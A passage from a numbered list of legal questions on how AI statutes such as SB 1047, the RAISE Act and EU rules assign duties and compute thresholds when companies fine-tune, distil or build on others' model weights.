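7. When one company builds on another's weights, whose compute counts, and does either company owe a duty for the result? (Company training on open weights, current state laws)
8. Can a model meet the statute's definition while its developer does not? (Distiller, original RAISE Act)
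9. Can a developer find out whether the duty applies if the answer depends on another company's secret figures? (Distiller, EU rules)
10. If someone cheaply removes a model's safeguards, who has to take care over the new version? (Start-up with a cheap fine-tune, SB 1047)
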